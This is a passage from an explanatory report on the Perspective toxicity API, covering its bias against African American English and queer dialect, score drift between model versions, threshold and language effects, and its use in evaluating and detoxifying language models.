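When workers knew the dialect of an AAE tweet, the share who said it could offend someone fell from 42.5% to 33.1%. In the second row, only the drop for race was statistically significant.

The experiment shows that context changes labels, but not that the lower ratings are correct. Besides naming the dialect, the instructions told workers that certain words, including the suffix "-ass", count as harmless in AAE, so some workers may have just followed the hint. About three quarters of the workers were white, and the paper notes that a wish not to seem prejudiced could also have affected their answers. A later study, *Annotators with Attitudes*, found that raters' beliefs about race also affect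 their ratings. Speakers of AAE would have been better judges of what the tweets meant.

Better labels seem to help more than technical repairs. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, trained classifiers other than Perspective on the larger of the two datasets and tried several ways to reduce dialect errors.

| Training method | False positive rate on AAE tweets | Tweets flagged, African American authors | Tweets flagged, white authors |
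|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Training designed to discount dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Only the hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

To correct the labels, the team had the language model GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a classifier rated the rewritten version of a "toxic" tweet as harmless, the team relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the authors checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

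The method assumes that a tweet and its translation deserve the same label. But GPT-3 often removed the swearing along with the dialect, turning "forget about yo ass" into "forget about you", so the new labels partly reflect a decision that such words don't count as toxic. Zhou and colleagues advise against using the method in practice and recommend pairs written by people, with AAE speakers as raters.

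### Is it the dialect or the swearing?

One objection to the correlations is that the dialect model and the toxicity scorer may be responding to the same words. If "ass" makes a tweet look more like AAE and also raises its toxicity score, the two scores will be correlated even if the toxicity scorer treats AAE grammar like any other. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, acknowledge that they can't rule this out in their results.

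The comparisons on general tweets also assume that AAE tweets are no more toxic on average than others. Sap and colleagues acknowledge this and add that checking the assumption would take a deep understanding of how different communities swear. The assumption is a fair starting point, but people use Twitter for different things, and a group that mostly jokes with friends may well swear more than one that mostly shares news.

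Davidson and colleagues tried to control for the shared words by comparing tweets that contained the same one. They trained a classifier on each of five datasets. The one trained on the smaller of the two datasets above labelled 22.2% of tweets by likely AAE users as hate speech or offensive language, compared with 8.4% for likely users of white-aligned English. The N-word with an "-a" ending appeared in 2.25% of the first group's tweets and 0.15% of the second's, and "bitch" in 1.7% and 0.5%. Those differences can explain only about 3 points of the 14-point gap, so other words or the grammar must account for the rest.

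Among tweets containing that form of the N-word, the same classifier put more than 99% from both groups into one of the two categories, which left almost no room for a gap. It chose "hate speech" more often for the white-aligned tweets (64.5% against 57.8%), which makes some sense because the word is more hostile when outsiders use it. Among tweets containing "bitch", a classifier trained on the larger dataset showed the opposite pattern, predicting hate for 7.4% of the AAE users' tweets and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones. So some difference remains between the groups even when their tweets share a keyword, though a second swear word could explain it.

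Harris and colleagues took about 6,000 AAE tweets with swear words, replaced those words with milder ones and ran two BERT classifiers trained on the same two datasets. After the change, the first classifier labelled 64% of the tweets offensive, down from 96%, and the second labelled 5% hateful, down from 28%. Grammar seemed to matter much less. In a set of 50,000 AAE tweets, the first classifier labelled 28.5% offensive overall, and the share was between 25% and 29% for tweets with each of four kinds of AAE grammar.

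This is good evidence that swearing is the larger cause, but it doesn't rule out an effect of grammar. The study compared tweets that had a given grammatical feature with other AAE tweets, not with the same sentences in standard English. Some entries in the grammar list, such as "gonna", are common in all informal English, and others contain swear words. The swear-word replacements were also imperfect. In a sample of 50 rewritten tweets, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the swearing experiment and broadly confirmed the result, but found that its size depended on how they replaced the words.

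### A wider test of Perspective

Resende and colleagues tested Perspective itself and five other tools on 500 tweets, captions from 634 YouTube film reviews, and transcripts of interviews with African American speakers and with white speakers from Ohio. In each text they counted expressions from a dictionary of Black American speech that has more than 1,800 entries. They then used a regression to estimate how the count related to the score, holding constant the text's parts of speech and its use of word categories such as swearing and sexual language.

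| Texts | Coefficient for AAE expressions | Coefficient for swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| YouTube | 0.25 | 1.45 |
| Interviews | 0.33 | 3.03 |

The swearing figures for YouTube and the interviews come from *On the Bias of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Andrade, 2023), the master's thesis the paper is based on. Each coefficient gives the effect of going from the lowest count in the data to the highest. If the coefficients are in log-odds, as is usual for logistic regression, 0.22 would raise a score of 0.50 to about 0.56.

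The count of dictionary expressions is a poor measure of dialect, though. The dictionary includes ordinary words such as "baby", "back" and "bad", as well as "ass". The white and African American interviewees used its expressions at nearly the same rate, about 0.97 and 0.96 per sentence. A high count could therefore reflect chatty speech, or swearing that the controls failed to catch.

The Twitter regression contains a better measure, a yes-or-no variable for whether a dialect model classified the tweet as AAE. Its coefficient for Perspective was only 0.05, enough to move a score from 0.50 to 0.51. This may underestimate the effect of dialect, because some of the controls, such as informal language and internet slang, are part of how people write AAE online. In the interviews, the corresponding variable for the speaker's group had no significant effect.

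The paper and the thesis also differ on swearing. The paper reports that removing texts with swear words made no significant difference, while the thesis reports that swearing appeared to widen the gap between AAE and standard English on Twitter. Swearing raises Perspective's score in any dialect. Andrade reports a score of 0.03 for "I love you" and 0.47 for the same sentence with "f*cking" in it.

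In a final test, the researchers looked for pairs of texts with similar meanings where one had a very high score and the other a very low one. In the interviews, the higher-scoring text had more AAE expressions in 187 of 243 pairs and fewer in only 30. On YouTube, it had more in 272 of 568 pairs and fewer in 209. These pairs provide little evidence about Perspective in particular, because they combine the results of all six tools and a language model matched the texts fairly loosely.

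### Drag queens and reclaimed slurs

Toxicity scoring is also sensitive to dialects other than AAE. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, examined how it handles "mock impoliteness", the playful rudeness that some LGBTQ people use to cope with hostility. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, summarise that study's finding that the toxicity tool behind The New York Times's comment section rated tweets by contestants on *RuPaul's Drag Race*, a televised drag competition, as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists.

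The comparison between drag queens' and white nationalists' tweets is a good warning against using toxicity scores to rank people by how hateful they are, but it is weaker evidence of a dialect error. White nationalists can write politely, and a model trained to score rudeness may correctly give a polite racist tweet a lower score than a cheerful tweet full of swearing. To show an error, someone would have to judge the drag queens' tweets one by one.

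Dorn's team obtained judgements of that kind for reclaimed slurs. They turned tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles into 109 templates, such as "intergenerational [slur] friendships are soooo important", and filled the gaps with eight LGBTQ slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged whether the texts were harmful, with two annotators per text. They answered twice, once assuming the author belonged to the group the slur refers to and once assuming the author did not.

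The team tested five off-the-shelf language models. The large language models did worst on texts that showed signs of in-group authorship, with an F1 of 0.24 or less. That score may be low partly because few such texts are harmful. The researchers had also picked tweets that Detoxify, an open-source toxicity model, scored as highly toxic, so the results can't be used to estimate an error rate for ordinary posts.

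The double labels show a limit that better training can't remove. Perspective receives only the text, so if the same words are harmless from one author and harmful from another, it must be wrong about one of the two. A tester should therefore keep reclaimed slurs separate from sentences whose meaning doesn't depend on who wrote them.

### Four versions of each sentence

A better test would use four versions of each sentence, with and without AAE grammar and with and without a swear word. The swear word has to be the same in both dialects. The scores in this example are invented.

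| | No swear word | Swear word |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | "They are usually at my house." 0.05 | "They are usually at my damn house." 0.35 |
| AAE | "They be at my house." 0.11 | "They be at my damn house." 0.53 |

Comparing the scores down each column shows that AAE grammar adds 0.06 without the swear word (0.11 − 0.05) and 0.18 with it (0.53 − 0.35). Comparing them across each row shows that swearing adds 0.30 in standard English and 0.42 in AAE.

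The top left and bottom right sentences differ by 0.48, but comparing only those two would not show how much of the difference comes from dialect. The swear word adds 0.30 in standard English, and AAE grammar adds 0.06 on its own. The remaining 0.12 appears only when the two occur together, because "damn" raises the score more in an AAE sentence. At a threshold of 0.5, only the AAE version of the sentence with the swear word would be flagged.

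The pair "I saw him yesterday" and "I saw his ass yesterday" can't be divided up this way, because the swear word is the dialect feature. Such phrases need a separate set, in which the score is compared only with what AAE speakers think of the sentence. If they find it harmless, a score of 0.95 is an error whatever the cause. The four versions help identify the remedy, because a developer would fix a high score caused by "be" differently from one caused by "ass".

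For *n* sentences, the average effect of grammar without swearing is

effect = (1/*n*) Σ (*s*(AAE) − *s*(standard)),

where *s* is the score of the version without a swear word. The same formula applied to the versions with swear words gives the second effect. With 100 sentences whose differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error would be 0.01, so an average effect of 0.06 would stand out clearly. The tester should also count how often only the AAE version crosses the threshold.

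Some AAE speakers check that each version sounds natural and that the AAE and standard versions mean the same thing. Others rate the sentences using the written definition of the attribute, each seeing only one version of any sentence so that they don't compare the wordings. Their ratings replace the assumption that both dialects are equally toxic on average. The 0.18 difference between the two "damn" sentences is entirely a scoring error if the raters find them equally harmless, but partly justified if they find the AAE version somewhat ruder.

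The tester should settle some details before looking at any scores. The sentences should use standard spelling, because words like "fuhgit" would add a third effect, which the tester can study separately. They should also cover several grammatical features, because a scorer might react to "ain't" and ignore the habitual "be". The replication by Bose and colleagues found that results depend on the choice of replacement words, so the tester should fix the swear words in advance and use more than one.

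The test set also needs harmful sentences, because a scorer trained on little AAE might miss threats written in it. For example, "I'm finna burn your house down" is the same threat as "I'm about to burn your house down". If the first sentence received a low threat score, an AAE-speaking victim would have less protection, and a test with only harmless sentences would not detect the problem.

### Which scores and versions the evidence covers

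Most of the dialect evidence is older than Jigsaw's 2022 multilingual model, which did not score English at first.

| Perspective score | Evidence from before the 2022 model | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Sap and colleagues: sentence pairs, and correlations from December 2018 | Resende and colleagues: regressions and sentence pairs |
| Identity attack | No direct test of dialect; HateCheck's reclaimed slurs come closest | None found |
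| Threat | None found | None found |

Resende and colleagues cite Perspective's website as of January 2023, so their scores probably date from around then. They don't identify the model that produced the scores, and English may still have been on the older one. Their study therefore retested the service after 2022, but not necessarily the new model. Later work has looked at questions other than dialect. *An Evaluation of the Google Perspective API by Race and Gender* (Nakka, 2025) used a million tweets sent to US state legislators and found that Perspective predicted toxicity towards men better than towards women.

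A test of another model hints that Perspective's identity attack score may be sensitive to dialect. *How AI Fails* tested toxic-bert, a widely used open toxicity model, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for AAE as for standard American English. Its "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. A ratio that large can come from tiny scores, such as 0.001 and 0.0088, neither of which would cross any threshold in normal use. But the difference would still affect research that averages identity attack scores over thousands of AAE posts, because averaging applies no threshold. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent figure for Perspective.

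## Recording the version, language and threshold behind a score

Perspective could give the same text very different scores in different years. "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" scored 0.87 for toxicity in 2020 and 0.01 in February 2023 because Jigsaw had changed the model. Because of this score drift, two scores are only safely comparable if the same model produced them. Jigsaw did not tell users which model had produced a score, so the date of the query is the best substitute for a version number.

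### How far the scores moved

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, by Luiza Pozzobon and colleagues, measured the drift by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts. This dataset contains about 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. Every sentence is split into an opening and a continuation. Perspective had scored all the texts before September 2020, and Pozzobon's team sent them to it again in February 2023.

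| | Before September 2020 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Openings with a toxicity score above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of the openings | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average score of the continuations | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Whole sentences in the top quarter of the scale | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of toxic openings fell by 46%. (The paper's text gives 49%, which doesn't match its counts.) About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went from non-toxic to toxic.

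The dataset's design probably exaggerates the fall. Very high scores are rare on ordinary web pages, so a sample of 25,000 sentences from the top quarter of the score range will include many that the old model scored too high. A new model with different errors would lower many of those scores even if it were no more lenient overall.

But scores also changed for text that nobody had selected by its score. The evaluation of UDDIA, a technique for making language models less toxic, takes the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of each prompt and averages these maximums. That average fell from 0.332 to 0.236 when Pozzobon's team rescored the same continuations a few months after the UDDIA paper was published. The team found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the change.

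In April 2023 the team also rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, which had been running for about six months. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which changed the ranks of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, counting from the least toxic, because its share fell from 0.107 to 0.090. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places although its share stayed at 0.101.

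### Drift in the sub-scores

Pozzobon and colleagues compared the old and new scores of the openings for every attribute, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average change that would turn one set of scores into the other. For *n* texts, it pairs the lowest old score with the lowest new one, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on:

distance = (1/*n*) Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|,

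where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the *i*th lowest old and new scores. If three texts scored 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 before an update and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 after it, the distance is (0 + 0.1 + 0.4) / 3, or about 0.17.

| Attribute | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Threat | 0.189 |
| Severe toxicity | 0.153 |
| Toxicity | 0.097 |
| Profanity | 0.093 |
| Flirtation | 0.046 |

The distance for threat was 0.189, almost twice that for toxicity. The distance for identity attack was between those for toxicity (0.097) and severe toxicity (0.153). The average toxicity score fell by about as much as the toxicity distance, so nearly all the movement was downwards. The distance has no direction, so 0.189 alone doesn't show whether threat scores rose or fell. Scores for individual texts may have changed more than these figures suggest, because a rise in one text and a fall in another can cancel out when the scores are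 sorted.

Suppose a researcher scored a forum's 2019 comments in 2020 and its 2022 comments in February 2023. If threat scores drifted as much there as in RealToxicityPrompts, the forum's average threat score could change by up to 0.19 even if its members behaved the same way. That is more than the 0.13 gap between the median threat scores of QAnon's "Q" and 4chan's /pol/ board. The researcher could avoid this problem by scoring both years' comments in the same week, because the drift depends on when comments are scored rather than when they were written.

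Drift can also affect some groups more than others. Words such as "black" and "white" were prominent in the openings that were reclassified from toxic to non-toxic. An update like this could shrink the gap between two communities' scores if one discusses race more, and a researcher might conclude that this community had become more polite.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that maintainers of a growing benchmark rescore a fixed set of control texts each time they add a model. If the control scores change, the maintainers should rescore everything. The same precaution would work for a study that collects and scores comments over a year.

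### What Jigsaw told its users

Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group, where it warned that it could not notify users of every update and that scores might change without notice. Users could not score a text with an earlier model. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the service did not publish a changelog or give users any identifier for the model behind a score.

Some papers report "v1alpha1", which is the name of the interface, not a model version. Tabassum and colleagues used v1alpha1 for the r/Stalking comments in July 2025, and Hartmann and colleagues used it for their own scoring in 2026. The month Tabassum and colleagues report is therefore more informative than the label.

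Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain its models. Hartmann and colleagues point out that slurs and coded language keep changing, so a frozen model would miss more and more abuse. It would also have kept its early faults. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) lists scores from August 2017, when "I am a black woman" got 0.85 for toxicity. The rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts shows corrections in both directions. "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, while an opening with the phrase "metric fucktons of dog poop" rose from 0.29 to 0.80, which at least better reflects the swearing. Jigsaw could have numbered its models as it improved them, so that researchers knew when their instrument had changed.

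Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rescore old texts. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, covering toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. They collected the scores between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and recorded the time of each query in case Perspective was updated during those 14 weeks. The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts, so researchers can trace how that dataset's scores drifted from 2020 to 2026. It also includes HateCheck, so they can check whether the identity attack score still flags sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die", and whether harmless mentions of a group raise the threat score.

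### How a threshold can create a difference

Two groups can appear to differ at one threshold and not at another, even when the same model produces all the scores. In an invented example, a researcher scores 1,000 comments from each of two forums.

| Toxicity score | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or lower | 900 | 900 |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.7 | 80 | 40 |
| Above 0.7 | 20 | 60 |
| **Flagged at a threshold of 0.5** | **10%** | **10%** |
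| **Flagged at a threshold of 0.7** | **2%** | **6%** |

At a threshold of 0.5 the forums look equally toxic, but at 0.7 Forum B looks three times as toxic as Forum A. Forum B may have more comments that nearly everyone would find toxic. But suppose that 40 of its comments scored 0.75 instead of 0.65 only because they contain the word "gay". Without that error, both forums would have 80 comments between 0.5 and 0.7 and 20 above 0.7. The error would therefore account for the whole difference at 0.7 without changing the result at 0.5.

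Both thresholds are common in research, and studies often don't report which one they used. A study should therefore give its results at several thresholds or show the full distribution of scores. The treatment of scores equal to the threshold can also vary. The RealToxicityPrompts paper counts a score of 0.5 as toxic, but its code does not.

Vidgen and colleagues suggest not using a threshold. Instead, a researcher uses a labelled sample, like theirs from the election tweets, to fit a curve that converts each score into a probability of toxicity, and then adds up the probabilities. Fifty tweets with a probability of 0.2 each count as about ten toxic tweets. On labelled tweets held back for testing, this conversion reduced the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label (0 or 1), from 0.25 to 0.06.

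The method matters most for small samples. Ivan Lewis received only 3,700 tweets during the campaign, and the periods when he seemed to be under attack depended on the choice of threshold. For Diane Abbott, who received 126,000, a threshold of 0.8 and the recalibrated probabilities gave similar results. The recalibration curve is valid only for the model that produced the scores, so a model update requires labelling a sample and fitting the curve again.

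### The same message in another language

Comparing toxicity scores between countries can mislead because Perspective scored some languages higher than others. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) compared scores for German with those for other languages on Twitter and Wikipedia. They scored 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries in September 2022. The median toxicity score was 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 0.023 in the other countries.

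To test whether the German tweets scored higher because of their content, the team also machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. The German version typically scored higher, with a median difference of 0.085. Translation software can tone down insults, but the scores of Italian tweets barely changed after translation into English (a median difference of −0.006). Translating Italian tweets into both German and English produced a similar gap between those two languages, so the content of the German tweets is unlikely to explain it.

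The difference of 0.085 has a large effect on the number of flagged tweets. At a threshold of 0.7, a moderator would remove about ten times as many of these tweets in German as in English translation. Nogara and colleagues also report that the difference between the two versions grew with the German score, with a correlation of 0.9. This correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the English scores were mostly close to zero, so the difference nearly equalled the German score and had to rise with it.

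The team also scored the summaries of 12,279 Wikipedia pages that exist in both German and English. The German summaries again scored significantly higher, although most scores in both languages were far below a normal threshold.

When scores were compared to eight decimal places, the ten most common made up more than 10% of all scores for tweets from the German-speaking countries. Other languages had no such spikes. The cause is unknown, but the team found that neither letters such as "ä" nor particular words were responsible. Jigsaw's normalisation might be responsible, since a step function gives the same score to a range of model outputs, but nobody has tested this.

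The study covers only the toxicity score, so the size of any German error in identity attack or threat is also unknown. Such an error could distort comparisons between countries. Nogara and colleagues describe a study of YouTube comments after Islamist terror attacks that counted comments with identity attack scores above 0.9 as ethnic insults. These made up 2.7% of the French data, 5.4% of the German and 6.3% of the British. If identity attack has the same German error as toxicity, that error explains some of the gap between the French and German shares.

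Perspective could also miss abuse because of the language it was written in. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an English sentence that begins with a Hindi swear word in Latin letters. The sentence scored 0.10 for toxicity, but 0.97 with the English equivalent of the word. The researchers chose this single pair as an illustration, and Jigsaw later listed Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, among its supported languages.

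The same paper has broader evidence from 73 million tweets sent in India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. The team looked for words that were unusually common in each country's high-scoring tweets and put them into 33 template sentences. Local slurs, such as "presstitute" for an Indian journalist, often had too little effect on the score. "Muslim" and "feminist" raised it, most of all in sentences that already scored near the middle of the scale, where many researchers set their thresholds. Ratings by people from each country mostly supported the team's view of which effects were errors, though raters in Nigeria found some of the supposedly harmless words fairly offensive. On an Indian forum, the score could therefore miss local abuse and flag harmless comments about Muslims.

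### Long texts and deleted words

Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a post, roughly 80 to 90 English words. If those were harmless, the post would get the same score whether it ended with thanks or a death threat. A forum with long posts could therefore seem less threatening than one with short posts just because Perspective ignored more of its text. Researchers can split long posts into pieces and keep the highest score, but each extra piece adds a chance of a false alarm, so long posts would then tend to score higher.

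Cleaning the text before scoring it can also change the result. Tabassum and colleagues removed web addresses, hashtags and emojis, then used language-detection software to exclude non-English comments. They kept 10,845 of 11,875 comments. These steps are reasonable, but a hashtag can contain the insult and an emoji can show that a threat is a joke. A study of dialect should check whether the language filter discards more comments in AAE than in standard English.

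### What to record

| Item | What a study should report |
|---|---|
| Query date | The first and last day of scoring, separately from the dates when people wrote the texts |
| Attribute | The exact name, and whether the score is for the whole text or for one part of it |
| Threshold | The value, the reason for choosing it, whether a score equal to it counts, and the results at other thresholds |
| Language setting | The language code sent with each request, or the fact that Perspective detected the language itself |
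| Text length | The share of texts longer than 501 characters, and what the researchers did with them |
| Preprocessing | Everything removed or altered before scoring, and how many texts were dropped |

Perspective could return a summary score for the whole text and separate scores for sections of it. RealToxicityPrompts uses the summary score and HELM uses the first section's score, so their results would not be directly comparable even if both had queried the service on the same day.

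Pozzobon and colleagues also ask researchers to release the scored texts whenever possible, and advise readers to assume that scores are out of date if the texts are unavailable. If a paper gives no query date, readers know only that the scoring happened before publication. Comparisons within the paper may still hold if the researchers scored everything at the same time, but its figures should not be compared with those of another study.

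## Judging comparisons and model evaluations built on the scores

A study that compares two groups often compares the share of their texts that a scorer flags. Some flags are correct and others are false positives, so that share depends on the scorer's error rates as well as on how much harm the texts contain:

observed flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate).

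The true rate is the share of texts that are harmful, and sensitivity is another name for recall.

Suppose 2% of the comments on each of two forums are harmful and the scorer catches 80% of them. It wrongly flags 1% of the harmless comments on Forum A and 6% of those on Forum B, where people often name a minority or write in AAE.

| | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments flagged, as a share of all comments | 0.80 × 2% = 1.6% | 0.80 × 2% = 1.6% |
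| Harmless comments flagged, as a share of all comments | 0.01 × 98% = 0.98% | 0.06 × 98% = 5.88% |
| **Observed flag rate** | **2.6%** | **7.5%** |

Forum B looks almost three times as harmful as Forum A, although the true rates are equal. Collecting more comments would only make the false difference look statistically significant.

Unequal sensitivity can also create a difference, but a smaller one when harm is rare. If the scorer caught only 50% of the harmful comments on Forum B, the observed rate would fall by 0.6 percentage points, because sensitivity affects only the 2% of comments that are harmful, while the false positive rate affects the other 98%.

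### Correcting an observed rate

A researcher who knows both error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

true rate = (observed flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

For Forum A, this gives (2.58% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 2%. For Forum B, it gives (7.48% − 6%) / (80% − 6%) = 2%, so the difference disappears.

The error rates have to come from the same kind of text as the scores. The identity attack score's false positive rate on counterspeech, for example, was 21% in one test and more than 80% in another. Results for text written by people also may not apply to text from language models. Shen and colleagues found that Perspective's F1 for texts about gay people was 0.804 when people wrote them and 0.667 when language models did. For texts about straight people, F1 was higher on the language models' texts, at 0.834 compared with 0.757. F1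 depends partly on the mix of hateful and harmless texts, so these differences aren't a direct comparison of error rates, but they are a reason not to assume that error rates from one kind of text apply to the other.

The correction also becomes unstable when harm is rare. If the researcher assumed a false positive rate of 5% for Forum B instead of 6%, the corrected rate would be 3.3%. At 7% it would be 0.7%, and at 8% it would be below zero. Each point of error in the false positive rate moves the result by about 1.3 points here. An error of that size would matter much less on a forum where 20% of comments were harmful.

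To get Forum B's corrected rate to within half a percentage point, the researcher would have to label about 15,000 harmless comments just to measure the false positive rate precisely enough. Labelling a random sample of about 3,000 comments and counting the harmful ones would give the same margin of error without any scorer. The correction therefore saves work only when the researcher can reuse one set of error rates for many comparisons, such as a forum's monthly rates over several years, all scored by the same model.

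### How RealToxicityPrompts grades a language model

*RealToxicityPrompts* applies Perspective to text that a language model has written. The model receives the opening of a real sentence from the web, called a prompt, and writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Perspective scores each continuation for toxicity. Two figures summarise the results:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
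- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

In the original tests, OpenAI's GPT-3 had a toxicity probability of 0.87 for toxic prompts and 0.50 for non-toxic ones. Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scores 0.5 or higher, so the second figure does not mean that half of the continuations were toxic. If every continuation had the same independent chance of reaching that score, a chance of 2.7% would be enough to produce a toxicity probability of 0.50.

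Taking the worst of 25 continuations also magnifies false positives. Imagine two models that never write anything toxic. Perspective wrongly flags 1% of the first model's continuations and 6% of the second's, perhaps because the second mentions minorities more often. If the errors are independent, their measured toxicity probabilities will be 1 − 0.99²⁵ = 22% and 1 − 0.94²⁵ = 79%.

Perspective may also be less accurate on model-generated text than on human writing. Three of the benchmark's creators labelled 100 web documents and 100 outputs from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. Their labels matched Perspective's 88% of the time on the documents and 80% on the outputs. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) add in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that 20 tokens can be too few to judge, and that stopping at a fixed length can cut a word short and leave something like "ass" at the end.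 In their tests, Perspective's scores tended to match people's ratings better on longer continuations.

### When the prompt names a group

Language models tend to repeat words from their prompts. In GPT-2's continuations, *RealToxicityPrompts* found a correlation of 0.13 between a minority word ("woman", "gay" or "black") appearing in the prompt and appearing in the output. For "man", "straight" and "white" it was 0.08. Both correlations are weak, but this repetition can cause scoring errors. A prompt about a gay neighbour leads to more continuations that contain "gay", and the word can raise the score even if the continuation is kind. Shen and colleagues removed words one at a time to see which most affected Perspective's scores, and "gay" ranked first.

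Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, report identity attack scores for prompts that differ only in the gender word. The female version scored 0.356 and the male version 0.280, a difference of 0.076 that they attribute to the prompt templates. This difference can't establish that a language model is more hostile to women, because the scorer may give higher scores to any sentence with the female word. Scoring plainly harmless sentences with each word would test this. If the female versions scored 0.05 higher, only about 0.026 of the gap would be left to explain.

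*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) uses Perspective's toxicity score to compare what Chinese models write about different social groups and under different personas. It uses Perspective rather than a Chinese-language classifier that only labels text offensive or non-offensive, because continuous scores allow finer comparisons. But continuous scores also pick up small errors tied to a group's name, which a yes-or-no label might hide. The comparison between personas is safer if each persona writes about the same groups, because the groups' names then affect each persona's scores equally. A persona that swears or uses slang could still introduce another error.

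Errors can differ between models as well as between groups, and Shen and colleagues report numbers that show how much this matters. Their prompts asked for positive, neutral and negative text about each group, sometimes with instructions meant to defeat the model's safeguards. The last row of the table is derived from the study's published F1s and error rates, which are apparently for the identity attack score.

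| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that people labelled hateful | 1,079 of 1,501 (72%) | 321 of 1,047 (31%) |
| Harmless texts that Perspective flagged | 18.5% | 53.7% |
| All texts that Perspective flagged | about 72% | about 67% |

People judged GPT-3.5's texts hateful more than twice as often as GPT-4's. Perspective flagged the two models' texts at almost the same rate, because false positives offset most of the difference. The exact rates apply only to this unusual set of prompts, but a safety comparison that relied on the score would have missed most of GPT-4's improvement.

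### What detoxification did to dialect and identity text

Developers have also used toxicity classifiers to change what models learn or write, a practice called detoxification. Two experiments from 2021 measured its side effects, but both used models that are small by current standards, so their numbers do not describe current systems.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four methods to GPT-2:

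- DAPT trains the model further on non-toxic text.
- PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes.
- GeDi combines the model's word probabilities with those of a second, smaller model.
- Output filtering generates ten texts and keeps the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

All four methods were trained on labels from Jigsaw's Civil Comments data, so the experiment tests the effect of those labels, not of Perspective's scores. The team measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minorities.

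To test dialect, the team compared perplexity on AAE tweets and their equivalents in white-aligned English. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE versions. At GeDi's strongest tested setting, it was almost 400 times as high, though the team used a much milder setting in its main comparison.

Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 half-tweets with those of ordinary GPT-2. The detoxified models wrote less toxic text, but its quality was lower after AAE prompts than after white-aligned ones. Workers preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often after AAE prompts as after white-aligned ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the overall loss of quality probably came from training on news comments and testing on tweets. That mismatch would not explain why the loss was greater for AAE unless AAE was also rarer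 in the comments.

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind tested Perspective as a filter for training data. They removed every document with a toxicity score above a threshold from a large collection of web pages, then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the rest.

| Documents removed | Share of documents left |
|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.2 | 85% |
| Toxicity above 0.1 | 57% |
| Toxicity above 0.05 | 22% |

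These thresholds are far below the 0.7 to 0.9 that the paper calls advisable for moderation, so even a slight scoring error can get a harmless text removed. "I am a blind person" scored 0.39 in the disability tests, a score at which most moderators would keep it but all of these filters would remove it.

Filtering made the models worse at predicting every kind of text tested, as measured by loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity), and most of all text by or about marginalised groups. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on sentences about female actors (3.414) and male ones (3.412), but filtering raised it more for the sentences about women. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it. AAE tweets already had a higher loss than white-aligned ones (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened that gap too.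 AAE made up only 0.07% of the original documents.

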